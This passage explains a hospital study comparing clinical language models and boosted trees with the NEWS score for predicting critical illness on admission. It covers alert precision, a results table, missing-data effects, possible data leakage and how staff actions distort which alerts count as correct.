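The best model was a language model given extra training on clinical notes. Its inputs were the notes staff wrote when patients arrived, vital signs, blood tests and other data. At a score of 5 or more, NEWS found 32% of the critical cases, and 18% of its alerts were correct. When the model's cut-off was set to find the same share of cases, 85% of its alerts were correct. Of 1,000 patients, about 50 would become critically ill, and both methods would find 16 of them, but NEWS would raise about 89 alerts and the model about 19. Watson and colleagues report that all their models produced fewer daily alerts than NEWS except at the highest sensitivities.

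The next table uses average precision, which averages the share of correct alerts over all possible cut-offs. Random guessing would score about 0.05 here. The basic data are vital signs, personal details, a few blood values, the main diagnosis and admission details. The extended data add more blood tests and measures of frailty and existing illness.

| Method | Inputs | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
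| NEWS | Vital signs | 0.12 |
| Boosted trees | Basic data | 0.39 |
| Boosted trees | Extended data | 0.70 |
| General language model | Extended data and arrival notes | 0.44 |
| Clinical language model | Extended data | 0.66 |
| Clinical language model | Basic data and arrival notes | 0.92 |
| Clinical language model | Extended data and arrival notes | 0.92 |

The models' lead over NEWS is large, but all of them had more information. The boosted trees' improvement from the extended data was larger than their lead over NEWS with the basic data. Watson and colleagues did not train a model on the vital signs alone, which would have shown how much of the lead comes from better logic. The two language models performed very differently on the same inputs, so using a neural network does not guarantee a good result. NEWS was also at a disadvantage because the study used only values from admission,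 while nurses recalculate the score throughout a patient's stay. Official guidance does not recommend using NEWS alone to sort patients on arrival.

Many values were missing from the records, and the researchers chose models that accept gaps instead of filling them in. As in the hearing data, a gap can carry information, and patients without a recorded NEWS score tended to be younger and to die less often. However, some values were missing only because staff were busy, so a model that has learned to associate gaps with good health could underestimate the risk on a crowded night. Its predictions could also worsen if the hospital started testing everyone. Watson and colleagues did not test either possibility and recommend further research on missing data.

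A test on old records can also mislead about how well a model would work on a ward. The basic data include the main diagnosis. The researchers say they used only data from admission, but the American charts show that values from the start of a visit can be entered hours later. If that happened in Salford, the model had information in the test that it would not have in live use.

Staff decisions also influence what counts as a correct alert. If a high NEWS score prompts early treatment that keeps a patient out of critical care, the record shows a high score without a critical event, and the study counts a useful alert as a false one. An unnecessary alert can also count as correct if the high score itself leads staff to move the patient to critical care. Similarly, a worried nurse may write a more alarming arrival note and also press for critical care, so a model that uses the note would partly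 be predicting the staff's decision.

Some evidence from live use supports NEWS. Watson and colleagues cite reports that after hospitals introduced scores like NEWS, deaths from sepsis and acute illness fell by 20% and cardiac arrests in hospital fell by half. These figures compare different periods, so other improvements in care may have contributed. Watson and colleagues call for studies of their own models in working hospitals. A hospital could first run a model without showing its alerts to doctors, log each alert with the data available at that minute, and compare the alerts with NEWS. To find out whether patients benefit, it would then have to let some wards act on the alerts while others continued with NEWS.
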